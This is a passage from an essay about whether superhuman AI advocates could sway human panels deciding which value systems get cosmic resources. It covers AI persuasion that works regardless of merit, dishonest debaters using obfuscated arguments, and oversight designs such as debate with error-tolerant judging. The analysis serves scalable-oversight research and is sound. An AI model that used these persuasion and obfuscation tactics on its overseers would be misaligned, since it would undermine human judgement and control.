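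This solution has at least two gaps. Kripke noted that it doesn't stop a person from avoiding the evidence, as an adjudicator could by not reading one side's documents. It also doesn't cover evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge. An adjudicator could dismiss forty small points one at a time and never consider that together they made a strong case.

Some philosophers accept part of the dogmatist's conclusion. Kripke later wrote that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) argues that there may be nothing wrong with ignoring evidence against something you know, if you mainly want to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones. The article distinguishes two senses of "should". In one sense, a gravely ill woman should drink from the cup in front of her if it contains a cure, even if she has no idea that it does. In that sense, an adjudicator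 who is right about the doctrine should ignore the advocate. The article extends this to people who know that they know, but hearings are for cases in which people dispute whether someone has that knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Bob Beddor (2019) that it is irrational to plan to avoid contrary evidence. He builds on I. J. Good's proof that gathering more evidence is the best policy when doing so has almost no downside. Listening to an ordinary witness usually meets that condition, but listening to an advocate that can talk the panel into nearly anything may not, because the panel risks being misled.

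The same encyclopedia entry has an example more useful to an adjudicator. An auditor expects to be given a biased list of facts and ignores it when it arrives. He isn't being dogmatic, because he has independent grounds for thinking the list is biased. Similarly, an adjudicator can give little weight to feeling convinced if she has reason to think the advocate could make almost anyone feel that way. But she has to apply the same discount to the advocate for exclusion. If she distrusts only the arguments for admission, she is judging them by their conclusion.

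An adjudicator who gives both advocates equally little weight ends up near where she started, so the result is not neutral. If the doctrine is repugnant, she would exclude it. That would protect her from a brilliant case for something abhorrent, but the hearing would do little for a group that everyone had misjudged.

### Would ignoring arguments have prevented past moral errors?

Mill's historical examples suggest that telling people to ignore clever arguments for strange conclusions often wouldn't have prevented mistakes. An Athenian court condemned Socrates to death for impiety and for corrupting the young, and Mill thinks the jurors honestly believed he was guilty. The emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill considers one of the wisest and gentlest of rulers, persecuted the Christians because he thought belief in the traditional gods held society together, and he could not believe the new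 religion's claims. Such advice would only have encouraged the jurors and the emperor. But Socrates did get to speak in his own defence, so a hearing doesn't guarantee the right decision either.

Eugenics is a better example for those who want to resist arguments they can't answer. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay had researched the history of forced sterilisation and found that almost everyone involved, including the Supreme Court, had very convincing arguments for it. The only justice who dissented in Carrie Buck's case was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considers wrong about everything else. A few more justices as stubborn as Butler might have prevented her sterilisation. But he gave no reasons for his dissent, so we don't know whether he was resisting an argument he couldn't answer or thought he had a better one.

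A general rule for ignoring arguments protects whatever people already believe. It helps when a clever new theory, such as eugenics, threatens a sound moral scruple, but it does harm when the existing belief is wrong. Alexander admits this. He thinks people who lack his defence are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get everyone else to consider it.

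A narrower rule, under which people resist arguments for making others suffer but stay open to arguments for sparing them, might have a better record. It would have counted against sterilising Carrie Buck and persecuting the Christians without hindering the abolition of slavery. Some rules for hearings would go further and put certain exclusions beyond argument. The narrower rule still leaves room for dispute, since Marcus Aurelius believed the persecution was saving society from collapse, and excluding a group also harms its members. But an adjudicator who followed it could reject arguments for making the lower class suffer and still listen carefully to evidence that nobody would suffer.

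## Could superhuman advocacy win admission for values that really are abhorrent?

A superhuman advocate could probably win admission for some abhorrent value systems, though no experiment has tested this. Even an adjudicator who has resolved to resist arguments for cruelty may not recognise cruelty when a good enough advocate describes it. A doctrine as blunt as that of the suffering lower class would be one of the harder ones to defend. Whether admitting an abhorrent value system would be a mistake depends on what makes it abhorrent.

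### What "really abhorrent" could mean

Moral realists think that moral questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, it could be a fact that nobody should make a lower class suffer for the glory of its rulers. A panel that admitted a doctrine endorsing such suffering would then have made a mistake, even if all twelve members and everyone born after them approved of it.

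Other philosophers think that what a person should value depends on what she would value after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts, unlimited time and no errors in reasoning. The panel can still make a mistake on this view, because its members might vote for a doctrine they would reject after ten years of careful thought. But mistakes are harder to define, since people may still disagree after reflecting. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that, if there are no moral facts, there is little reason to expect different methods of reflection to reach the same conclusions. If seven of the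 twelve members would end up rejecting the doctrine and five accepting it, admitting it would be a mistake only by the standards of the seven.

Ideal reflection presumably includes hearing the best arguments. If a superhuman advocate supplies them, an adjudicator's reflective opinion might be whatever the advocate wanted. Anyone who calls that a mistake has to explain why the advocate's influence was manipulative, and people will disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation.

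"Abhorrent" might also mean only that society condemns the doctrine at present. In that case, persuasion can change the correct answer. Forethought uses Mormon polygamy to show how quickly a moral convention can change under pressure. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the United States government pressed the Church to abandon it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If AI advocates persuaded a whole society to accept the doctrine of the suffering lower class, it would no longer be abhorrent in this sense, and admitting it would not be a mistake. The organisers could insist on the conventions that held when the hearing began, but an opinion poll would then settle the case and the panel would not need advocates.

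Mistakenly admitting abhorrent values is therefore a lasting danger only if there are moral facts, or if people have reflective values that a clever advocate can't simply rewrite.

### Four premises

The argument that superhuman advocacy could produce false admissions has four premises:

1. AI advocates can become more persuasive than any human.
2. Their persuasiveness does not reliably depend on how good their case is.
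3. Nobody can check a moral verdict against anything outside human judgement.
4. Admission may be hard to reverse.

An advocate who can persuade people regardless of merit could get them to vote for admitting an abhorrent doctrine. Without an outside check, people might not notice the mistake, and if the adherents' share is permanent, noticing it might not help.

AI systems are already more persuasive than people in text. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best human persuader in their first two experiments moved listeners by 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially agreed less. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, though this may partly be because people who already agree have less room to move.

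However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Being more persuasive than any human is also different from being able to persuade anyone of anything. Even a brilliant player can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. If argument can only move people a short way towards a doctrine they find repugnant, a superhuman advocate could still lose. Nobody has measured how far argument can move people towards such a doctrine.

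Most of the evidence that AI systems can persuade people of a view regardless of its merit comes from systems that had no opponent. These systems were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and could move people towards either of two opposed moral principles. An opposing advocate helps judges with factual questions, but nobody knows whether it helps with moral ones.

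The panel has no outside check as conclusive as the one an engineer has. If someone talks an engineer into a bad design for a bridge, she will find out when it falls down, and nobody can dispute the collapse. If the panel admits the doctrine and its rulers do exactly what they promised, no later event will prove that their glory was not worth the suffering. People can still test moral views by looking for contradictions, asking outsiders, and listening to those whom a practice affects. Such tests can expose a mistake, but an advocate can dispute each of them.

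Evidence is hardest to find on whether anyone could reverse an admission, because nobody has ever allocated star systems. Forethought lists early decisions that restrict later generations among the things that could prevent a good future. Distance could make such decisions especially hard to undo. If the adherents settled a region a thousand light years away, an order to stop would take a thousand years to arrive, and they could spend that time preparing to refuse. But nearby settlements might depend on their neighbours for a long time, and the terms of admission could greatly affect how reversible it is.

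### Is philosophy too slow to check the verdict?

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency (Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*). He thinks people underestimate how hard it is to check philosophical conclusions. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as a method that may be able to solve any problem but is painfully slow. Mathematicians can end a dispute by producing a proof, while philosophers have debated some questions for thousands of years without a final answer.

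Dai compares philosophy to a computer program that can keep revising its output indefinitely. Such a program may be certain to reach the right answer eventually, but someone who checks the output at a given moment can't tell whether it is right yet. A panel that votes after a two-week hearing has the same problem, because it judges the arguments only once. An endorsement from professors might not reassure Dai much, because in *Wei Dai's Shortform* he accuses the whole academic philosophy community of tending towards overconfidence.

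Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate between AI systems, has looked for a way to tolerate human errors without first finding them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he assumes that human judges are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He therefore lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule up to that fraction of the judges' answers. If the claim survives, its support doesn't depend on any small set of human answers.

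For example, the advocate for exclusion might have the right to overrule two answers in every hundred. If the case for admission rested entirely on the panel's judgement that a life of hereditary service can be worth living, the advocate would overrule that judgement and the case would fail. A case with many independent supports would survive.

Irving points out a difficulty with this method. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally face, but debaters might steer them towards strange questions that they usually get wrong. The panel members acquired their moral sense among families, employers and neighbours, so they may misjudge the doctrine, which concerns a billion star systems.

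In a comment on Irving's post, Dai asked how anyone could verify the error rate by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers to compare against. He also suggested that researchers could raise the assumed error rate until AI systems stopped making progress on a useful task, then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

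Neither suggestion would help a hearing much. A larger panel with more time would catch careless mistakes, but it could easily miss a moral error that everyone had learned as a child. And progress in a moral verdict can't be measured, so nobody could use it to adjust the error rate.

In another online discussion, the two men also disagreed about the slowness of philosophy. Dai said that several formal solutions to philosophical problems had looked good at first but turned out to be flawed, so there was no quick way to become confident in one. He worried that people who accept a wrong philosophical idea are hard to talk out of it. A superhuman advocate would put a great deal of pressure on humanity's progress in philosophy, which Dai worried probably couldn't withstand much pressure from outside.

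Irving was more hopeful. He compared our philosophical theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong in general but works well within limits that physicists can describe. AI debaters might be unable to explain a better theory to people but still be able to show them that a question falls outside the limits of their current one. People could then decline to rely on an answer. He accepted that this works only if people can manage without an answer.

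A hearing may not let the panel leave the question open, because the panel can only admit or exclude, and somebody will still end up with the one percent if it declines to decide. Irving's team at the UK AI Security Institute also intended its plan for questions about AI research and left out value judgements. Irving's reply reasonably defends debate for technical work, but Dai's worry seems stronger for hearings. That worry doesn't favour exclusion, though, because philosophers would take just as long to certify that a doctrine deserves nothing.

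AI systems might make philosophical progress much faster. Forethought thinks it very likely that they will eventually reason about ethics better than any human, and imagines each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. The panel would still have to decide whether to trust the results. Forethought's list of topics for a podcast episode includes the question of whether people could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy, because it is hard to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own competence.

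### A softer description

The simplest way for the doctrine to win is for the panel to vote on a nicer-sounding version of it. The advocate for admission might describe a hereditary order whose members accept hardship in the service of a shared tradition, instead of saying that the lower class must suffer for the glory of its rulers. The advocate would not necessarily be lying, since the adherents may use these words themselves and "accept" could describe people who have never heard of an alternative.

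An equally capable opponent should be good at exposing a description that makes abhorrent values sound mild. It can ask who would hurt a particular child born into the lower class, how often, and what they would do if she walked away. Asking these questions doesn't take superhuman skill, and the panel can understand the answers without special knowledge. The danger is greater if the panel assumes that both advocates are exaggerating and settles on something in between. An advocate that expected this could describe the values as even milder than it wanted the panel to believe.

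There is some evidence that warm language is not what makes persuaders effective. Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders who reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or attentive listening did no better than those who reported relying on facts. But a softened description could still matter because it affects what the panel thinks it is voting on.

### A chain of plausible premises

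A panel that understood the doctrine perfectly might still be argued into admitting it. Human philosophers already argue from plausible premises to conclusions that most people find repugnant. For example, *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) defends the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any world full of happy people, a world with enough people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit, who discovered the proof and named the conclusion, recoiled from it.

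Huemer's main argument compares three imaginary worlds. He represents wellbeing with numbers, where lives above 0 are worth living and lives below 0 are not.

| World | Inhabitants and their wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | 1 million people at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | 100 million people at 3 | 300 million |

World A+ has the same million people as A, each slightly happier, and another 99 million whose lives are worth living. Huemer's first premise is that A+ is better than A, since the change is good for everyone who would exist. World Z has as many people as A+, but with higher total wellbeing, a higher average and complete equality. His second premise is that Z is better than A+. The third is that if Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. It follows that a hundred million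 barely worthwhile lives are better than a million wonderful ones, and similar examples with other numbers lead to the general conclusion.

Each premise is hard to reject. Someone who rejects the third might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. She could then pay a small fee for each exchange and keep trading among the three until she ran out of money. Huemer also argues that theories which avoid the conclusion have worse implications. If only average wellbeing matters, for example, adding a few unhappy people to a very happy world can be better than adding many mildly happy ones, because the larger group would lower the average more.

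The advocate for admission could use the example almost unchanged. In world A+, a million people live very well and 99 million have lives that are barely worth living. If a lower class made its rulers slightly happier, and its members' lives were still worth living, Huemer's first premise would imply that creating that class improved the world. Huemer doesn't defend any such society. He compares worlds only by their inhabitants' wellbeing and explicitly leaves justice and freedom aside.

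The advocate for exclusion would have several good replies. The same premises rank Z above A+, so they favour an equal society over one with a lower class. The panel has no reason to leave justice and freedom aside. The argument also fails if the lives of the lower class are not worth living. If each of those lives were at −1 instead of 1, the total wellbeing of A+ would fall from 200 million to 2 million, far below that of A. But Huemer warns that people can easily mistake a life slightly below zero for one slightly above it, so the panel might be unable to tell which advocate was right about this.

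Humans needed no superhuman help to argue from plausible premises to the Repugnant Conclusion, and skilled philosophers have disagreed for decades about which step is wrong, if any. The conclusion may be true, so this example doesn't prove that plausible premises can lead people to a false moral conclusion. A superhuman advocate could presumably produce longer arguments and test each step on simulated adjudicators until it seemed obvious.

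Huemer also provides a method that the advocate could use against the panel's convictions. He thinks there is more reason to revise a moral intuition if:

- it conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions
- there is a plausible account of the biases behind it
- several independent arguments count against it
- it has little support from other intuitions or from theory
- there is a natural explanation of why the opposite view would be true

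These are sensible tests for people who want to find the truth, but a clever enough advocate could probably invent a plausible bias behind almost any conviction. Huemer suggests that people who compare A with Z imagine living in each world, and then mistake their preference for a moral judgement. The advocate could say the same about panel members who imagine themselves in the lower class. The panel members' conviction does much better on the other tests, because it fits with what nearly everyone believes about cruelty and consent.

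### Past mistakes and a small price

The advocate for admission might also concede that the doctrine looks repugnant but argue that the panel should not trust its reaction. Forethought suggests that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. The advocate could tell the panel that its revulsion is an accident of history, and remind it of harmless practices that earlier generations found disgusting.

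Past societies' mistakes about what is repugnant are a good reason for humility, but they give an adjudicator little reason to admit a particular doctrine that seems abhorrent. Suppose historians found that one in ten of the practices that past societies considered most repugnant were in fact acceptable. An adjudicator who knew nothing else might then give the doctrine a ten percent chance of being acceptable and a ninety percent chance of being abhorrent. The advocate for exclusion could add that the same argument could be made for anything people have ever condemned.

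A ten percent chance might be enough, however, if the panel also believed that admission meant giving up almost nothing. The advocate could say that losing one percent of resources is a small loss compared with the risk of taking nearly everything from decent people. If a wrongful exclusion would be fifty times as bad as losing one percent of resources, a ten percent risk of it is five times as bad as that loss, and admission looks like the better choice.

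Giving the doctrine one percent of resources can do far more harm than losing that one percent. Suppose that each percent adds 1 to the value of the future when people use it well, but subtracts 100, an invented figure, when they use it to make others suffer. The future is worth 100 without the doctrine and 99 − 100 = −1 with it. A ninety percent chance of losing 101 is far worse than a ten percent chance of losing 50. Someone who thought that suffering counted only as much as happiness would subtract 1 instead of 100, and the future would still be worth 98. The panel has to decide how much suffering counts, and the phrase "only one percent" distracts from that question.

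People are also bad at judging what small quantities add up to. Huemer cites a study in which people were more willing to wear seat belts after hearing their lifetime risk of traffic injury than after hearing the risk per trip. He also notes that very large numbers all feel much the same. The advocate for exclusion could point out that one percent of the Milky Way is a billion star systems, but the panel might not feel that suffering in a billion systems is much worse than suffering in a million.

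### Why the doctrine might still lose

The advocate for exclusion can answer each of these arguments for admission in terms the panel could understand. If exposing a bad argument is easier than making one convincing, greater skill on both sides should help the panel. This is a strong reason to doubt that superhuman advocacy would often win admission for an openly cruel doctrine. But the advocate for admission can try many arguments and needs only one to succeed. The panel might accept the rebuttals to forty-nine of them and still vote for admission because of the fiftieth.

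The history of the Repugnant Conclusion suggests that people can keep deep convictions despite very good arguments. Parfit set out the problem in 1984, and 24 years later, according to Huemer, most philosophers still rejected the conclusion because they found it repugnant, even though their work is to follow arguments. Some philosophers did accept it, though, and an advocate may not need to convince the whole panel. A conviction that cruelty is wrong is probably firmer than one about imaginary populations, since giving it up would affect how an adjudicator treats other people and how she sees herself.

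The measured effects of AI persuasion are modest, and a typical shift would leave an adjudicator who strongly opposes a doctrine still opposed to it. But she could still vote to admit it if the advocate convinced her that admission is a sensible precaution. Experiments that measure agreement with a position would not detect this effect.

Even if the effects of persuasion fade, they may last long enough to sway a panel's vote. About four and a half months after their charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to make a new decision about donating, and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversations, whether with AI or with canvassers. But the participants had already made their original donations, much as a panel would already have voted. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that AI's influence may depend on how often people talk to it. If so, a long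 hearing could renew the effect every day.

The doctrine of the suffering lower class would probably lose before a careful panel if the other side had an equally good advocate, because anyone who hears it stated plainly can see that it is cruel. Value systems whose cruelty is less obvious seem more likely to win. Their adherents might want to create digital minds that enjoy serving them, which Forethought thinks could be bad even if the enjoyment were real. The servants would not complain, and the advocate might not have to overcome any repugnance in the panel. If twenty abhorrent systems like this came before separate panels, each with an independent 5 percent chance of winning, the chance that at least one won would be 64 percent.

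### A superhuman case for exclusion

A superhuman advocate could also persuade a panel to condemn decent values, and this might be easier. For example, a group might want to use its share to create as many modestly happy people as possible, as in Huemer's world Z. Others may consider this a poor use of resources, but everyone in Z has a life worth living and nobody wants them to suffer. The advocate for exclusion could call the plan a galaxy of misery and mention that philosophers call the idea repugnant. Huemer complains that Parfit's name for it, the Repugnant Conclusion, was cruel. A panel that heard the name before the argument might never consider the argument fairly.

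The advocate could also argue that even a life worth living contains pain, that nobody should impose pain on people who have not agreed to it, and that people who don't exist yet cannot agree to anything. Creating these people would therefore be wrong. Each step sounds reasonable, but the argument implies that nearly every parent who has ever lived did wrong. An equally capable opponent would point this out, though a panel that already disliked the group might give the objection little weight.

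The advocate for exclusion could also draw on history, reminding the panel how often people have tolerated cruelty because it was somebody else's tradition. It could ask why anyone should accept even a one percent chance that these modest lives are really not worth living. Few unfamiliar value systems could meet that standard, because people can rarely be 99 percent sure that a way of life they have never seen involves nothing horrific.

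An advocate for exclusion often has less persuading to do, since panel members who find a group strange are already inclined to reject it. Forethought raises a similar concern that if people select against AI systems' moral conclusions that seem weird to them, they could lock in something mediocre. A decent value system that was really new would probably seem weird, and its adherents might have few human allies to help explain it.

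False exclusions may also be harder to notice afterwards than false admissions, which leave victims even if those victims never complain. When a panel excludes a decent value system, the people and communities it would have created never exist. Those who settle the star systems instead have little reason to reopen the case, and by then there may be nothing left to give back. If the same resources could support either world Z or world A, a panel that chose A would, on Huemer's figures, give up two-thirds of the possible wellbeing, though by his account most philosophers would still prefer A.

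## What could protect adjudicators, and at what cost?

Most simple ways to protect adjudicators reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. A rule that makes admission harder keeps out more abhorrent value systems but also more decent ones. To reduce both errors, a remedy has to help the panel tell the two apart, and remedies that might do this tend to be expensive or untested. Nobody has tried any of them in a hearing about values, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments on persuasion, debate and fact-checking.

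### Slowing the advocates down

When researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says AI companies and regulators could act to slow models down. Hearing organisers could cap each message at about fifty words and make advocates wait 90 seconds before replying. An adjudicator could then check the claims from one conversation in about one hour instead of three.

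Slowing the AI mainly helps the panel keep up, since the slowed AI still moved listeners by almost ten points. Limiting the total length of the hearing as well would hurt whichever side has more to explain. For a decent but unfamiliar value system, that is probably the advocate for admission, so strict limits on length could cause more false exclusions. With the doctrine of the suffering lower class, they might instead hurt the advocate for exclusion, who needs half an hour to explain why hardly anyone manages to leave. It seems better to limit only the pace and let the hearing run for weeks, although that would give the advocates more time to persuade the panel.

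### Checking the facts

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to debunk them. A similar rule at a hearing should mainly reduce whichever error depends on invented evidence. Somebody other than the advocates would have to enforce it, though software could do much of the checking. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims for their 2025 experiments.

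Automated checkers make mistakes too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It searched the web for evidence and labelled 87.7 percent of them correctly. A checker with that error rate would mislabel about nine of the 74 claims that two unconstrained advocates might make between them in fourteen minutes. The advocates could appeal against its labels, but the panel would then have another dispute to follow.

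Accurate claims can also be weaker evidence together than they seem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Suppose the advocate for admission cites forty genuine records of people leaving the lower class, all written by one chronicler whom the rulers employed. A checker that assessed each claim separately would pass all forty, and the panel might treat them as forty independent reasons. A good checker would have to report which claims share a source.

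The rule could also be unfair to a small or persecuted group that has few written records. If the checker marks members' accounts of their own lives as unverified, the panel may discount those accounts, and false exclusions would rise.

### Larger and more varied panels

A larger panel makes fewer random errors, but it amplifies any leaning its members share. In the invented example of adjudicators who judge the merits poorly and lean towards admission, a panel of twelve had a 49 percent chance of admitting the doctrine. A panel of 101, deciding by simple majority, would admit it about 77 percent of the time.

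A more varied panel might help more than a larger one, because people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who argue on theoretical grounds that varied juries could make it harder for a dishonest debater to exploit judges' errors. When Carro and colleagues tested this with AI judges, increasing a panel from three to seven did not reliably improve its accuracy. But variety affected how often judges in the minority gave up right and wrong answers during discussion. In panels of seven copies of one model, they gave up right answers 16.5 percent of the time and wrong ones 8.6 percent. In panels that mixed models and simulated personalities, they gave up right answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent.

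It may be hard to find judges who differ enough to correct each other. *SLMJury* (2026) tested ten three-member juries of AI judges, and the best jury was right 89.61 percent of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes, so they could seldom correct each other. People differ more than AI judges do, but perhaps not in how far AI can persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their listeners in 14 ways, including by demographics, politics and psychology, and AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 resulting groups.

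The most useful kind of variety on a hearing's panel would probably be in moral upbringing. A panel from several traditions is less likely to mistake one society's customs for the truth, so it might make fewer false exclusions. It might also make fewer false admissions, since an argument that appealed to members from one tradition might not persuade the rest. But the members would have less common ground, and might struggle to reach any verdict that needed ten votes out of twelve. Whoever chose the traditions would also have some influence over the result.

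### Waiting and voting again

Most of AI's effect on political opinions had faded after ten months, so a panel that voted again after a year might be largely free of the advocates' influence. Organisers could require both votes to favour admission, or count only the second. The delay would be a minor drawback compared with a permanent verdict, as long as somebody kept the disputed one percent unspent in the meantime.

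The effect of good arguments may also fade during a waiting period. Suppose the panel began with a false picture of a decent value system and the hearing corrected it. A year later, some members might have drifted back to their first impression. Researchers have not measured whether people keep well-founded changes of mind longer than unfounded ones. If they don't, waiting mostly favours the panel's initial opinion. When people find a group strange or repugnant, that opinion is usually to exclude it.

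The organisers could reduce this drawback by giving members a checked written record of both cases to reread before the second vote, with no further contact with the advocates. Arguments that relied on pressure and speed should then lose some force, while members could still find the evidence that had changed their minds. This seems cheap and sensible, though a well-written false argument might survive rereading.

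### A higher bar for admission

Raising the number of votes needed for admission is easy and certain to reduce false admissions, but it doesn't help the panel judge the merits any better. The table uses the invented model from earlier and assumes that twelve adjudicators vote independently. The first panel judges the merits well and doesn't lean either way, while the second judges them badly and leans towards admission.

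| Panel | Votes needed to admit | Chance of admitting an abhorrent system | Chance of excluding an acceptable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement, no leaning | 7 | 2% | 7% |
| Good judgement, no leaning | 10 | under 0.1% | 67% |
| Poor judgement, leans towards admission | 7 | 49% | 25% |
| Poor judgement, leans towards admission | 10 | 3% | 87% |

For the good panel, the higher bar prevents very few false admissions and makes false exclusions almost ten times as common. It prevents many more false admissions by the poor panel, but that panel then excludes nearly everything, so the hearing serves little purpose. A high bar therefore makes sense mainly when the organisers think that the panel is easy to mislead and that a false admission is far worse than a false exclusion.

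Some courts have instead made it harder to convict than to acquit. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, could acquit by a bare majority but needed a majority of two to convict. A hearing that copied this rule would make it harder to exclude a value system than to admit one. But wrongly admitting a value system could harm people for generations, which acquitting a guilty person usually doesn't, so the reasons for leniency are weaker here.

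The article also discusses a stranger rule of the same court, under which a unanimous vote to convict set the accused free. The rationale is that unanimity may mean something other than the evidence has swayed the judges. Suppose twelve people found the doctrine repugnant on Monday and all voted to admit it on Friday. The AI advocate might have shown them decisive evidence, or it might be able to persuade them of anything. The organisers could then hold a second hearing before a new panel, which would take time but would not prejudge the matter.

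### Admission that can be withdrawn

The panel could admit a value system provisionally and take back its share if the adherents turned out to be cruel. This would let the panel take more chances on unfamiliar groups, so it should wrongly exclude fewer of them. It would also give abhorrent groups a share more often, but each mistake would do less harm because the share could be taken back.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on a similar idea for AI systems that debate has trained to be mostly honest. They accept that such a system will make mistakes, and they propose using it only where a few bad decisions can't do much damage before its developers retrain it. Roughly, the worst damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. For provisional admission,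 the equivalent figure is the harm the adherents could do each year multiplied by the number of years before anyone could stop them.

Distance makes that second number large, because news of the cruelty must arrive before anyone can send an order to stop. Even at ten light years, the two messages together would take twenty years. Provisional admission is therefore much safer for nearby systems, or where local inspectors have the power to intervene. Even then, the people who suffered before the withdrawal would have no remedy.

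A group could also behave well only until the trial period ended. But if the majority could withdraw a share at any time, even decent groups would never be secure. Exclusion can be provisional too. The organisers could leave the disputed one percent unused for a century and then hear the case again. This would delay its use, but the share would still be there to give back.

### Exclusions closed to argument

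Another option is to write certain exclusions into the rules before any hearing begins. For example, the rules might deny a share to anyone who would make people suffer against their will for somebody else's glory. No advocate, however persuasive, could argue for an exception. This is the strongest protection against false admission if the rule is right. But a hearing could never reveal a false exclusion, because nobody may argue against the rule.

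That risk depends on who writes the list and when. In much of Europe in 1600, the authorities might well have put atheism on it. A short list limited to deliberately causing suffering seems less likely to contain such a mistake than a long list of repugnant beliefs.

Fixed exclusions wouldn't end the arguing either. The advocate for admission would say that the rule doesn't apply because members of the lower class accept their hardship and may leave. This would still be an improvement, because the panel would be deciding whether people can leave, the kind of question debate has helped human judges answer. The best such rules would probably fix the moral principle and leave the facts open. An adjudicator could then learn that a group had been misdescribed, but an advocate could not talk her out of her objection to cruelty.

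### Investigators instead of advocates

In an inquisitorial court, the judge or an official investigates the case instead of choosing between two opposing presentations. A proposal in Lawfare, a website on law and security, would have AI companies set up internal courts to interpret the documents that govern their models' behaviour. It suggests that the judges might do better to investigate cases themselves, as judges in small claims courts do, than to manage a formal contest.

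A neutral AI investigator would have no reason to exaggerate, and no model would have to argue against its own view. But no experiment seems to have compared investigators with advocates on questions about values, and the panel would rely on a single source. If the investigator shared its developer's revulsion at a doctrine, it might stop looking once it had found enough to condemn the doctrine, which would tend to increase false exclusions. An investigator that was too charitable would increase false admissions. In either case, there would be no opponent to point out the error.

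The two arrangements can be combined. An investigator could first establish what the adherents believe and how they treat people, with both sides free to challenge its report. The advocates would then argue only about what follows from the report.

### Debates that allow for human error

Irving's 2025 proposal protects against unidentified human errors by letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a small fraction of the judges' answers. Before the debate starts, that debater has to decide which answers it would overrule, because otherwise it could overrule any that hurt its case.

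Nobody could write a list of rejections covering every possible question, so Irving's solution is to save a copy of the debater once it has seen the topic. Whenever the debate depends on a question to the judges, the organisers ask the copy whether it would reject the judges' answer, then reset it so that it keeps no memory of the question. They also ask it about a random sample of questions to check that it stays within its limit on rejections. If both debaters had unlimited ability, the opposing debater could win exactly when it had an argument that survived any permitted set of rejections. The outcome is less clear for debaters of limited ability.

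The effect of the limit depends heavily on which questions count towards it. Suppose the organisers draw up 10,000 ordinary moral questions and let the advocate for exclusion reject two percent of the answers, or 200. The case for admitting the doctrine might depend on only 40 answers, all about inherited rank, so the advocate could reject every one. One reader of Irving's proposal raised a mathematical version of this worry, that the answers that matter to any particular question may be such a tiny fraction of all answers that the attacker can always reject them. A decent but unusual value system would be excluded in the same way, so false admissions would fall and false exclusions would rise.

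The organisers could instead count only the questions that come up at the hearing. If there were 50, the advocate could reject one answer. But the organisers would then have to assume that the panel was right about 98 percent of those questions, which is hard to believe when two very capable advocates chose them.

Buhl and colleagues discuss another weakness, the obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time. In the usual form of debate, a debater who can't point to a flaw loses, so a dishonest one can gain by making its case hopelessly complicated. In a newer design, one debater breaks its case into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. If slight changes in those estimates would change the result, the procedure gives no answer. For a technical question that can wait, no answer is safer than a wrong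 one. A hearing would need a rule about who gets the one percent when there is no answer, and that rule would decide many of the hardest cases.

### Studying the people who judge

All these remedies depend on how human judges behave. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), argue that people's judgements shape AI systems at every stage, from choosing the training data to checking finished models, yet their psychological and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, plural and contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and the difficulty of checking work that takes expertise to understand.

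All five would affect a hearing. The panel's verdict might change with the wording of the question, and its members could not read everything or check the history for themselves. They would also have to imagine a society that doesn't exist yet. Research could help with these problems, for instance by measuring a panel's leaning accurately enough for organisers to correct it. But a hearing is held because people disagree about values, and no study of human psychology would remove that disagreement.

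Many basic questions remain open. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether judges do better when organisers give more weight to confident answers, let them discuss the question first, or give them more time to reflect. Carro and colleagues offer early answers to the first two questions. Confidence-weighted voting did best among their human judges, and discussion added no measurable benefit.

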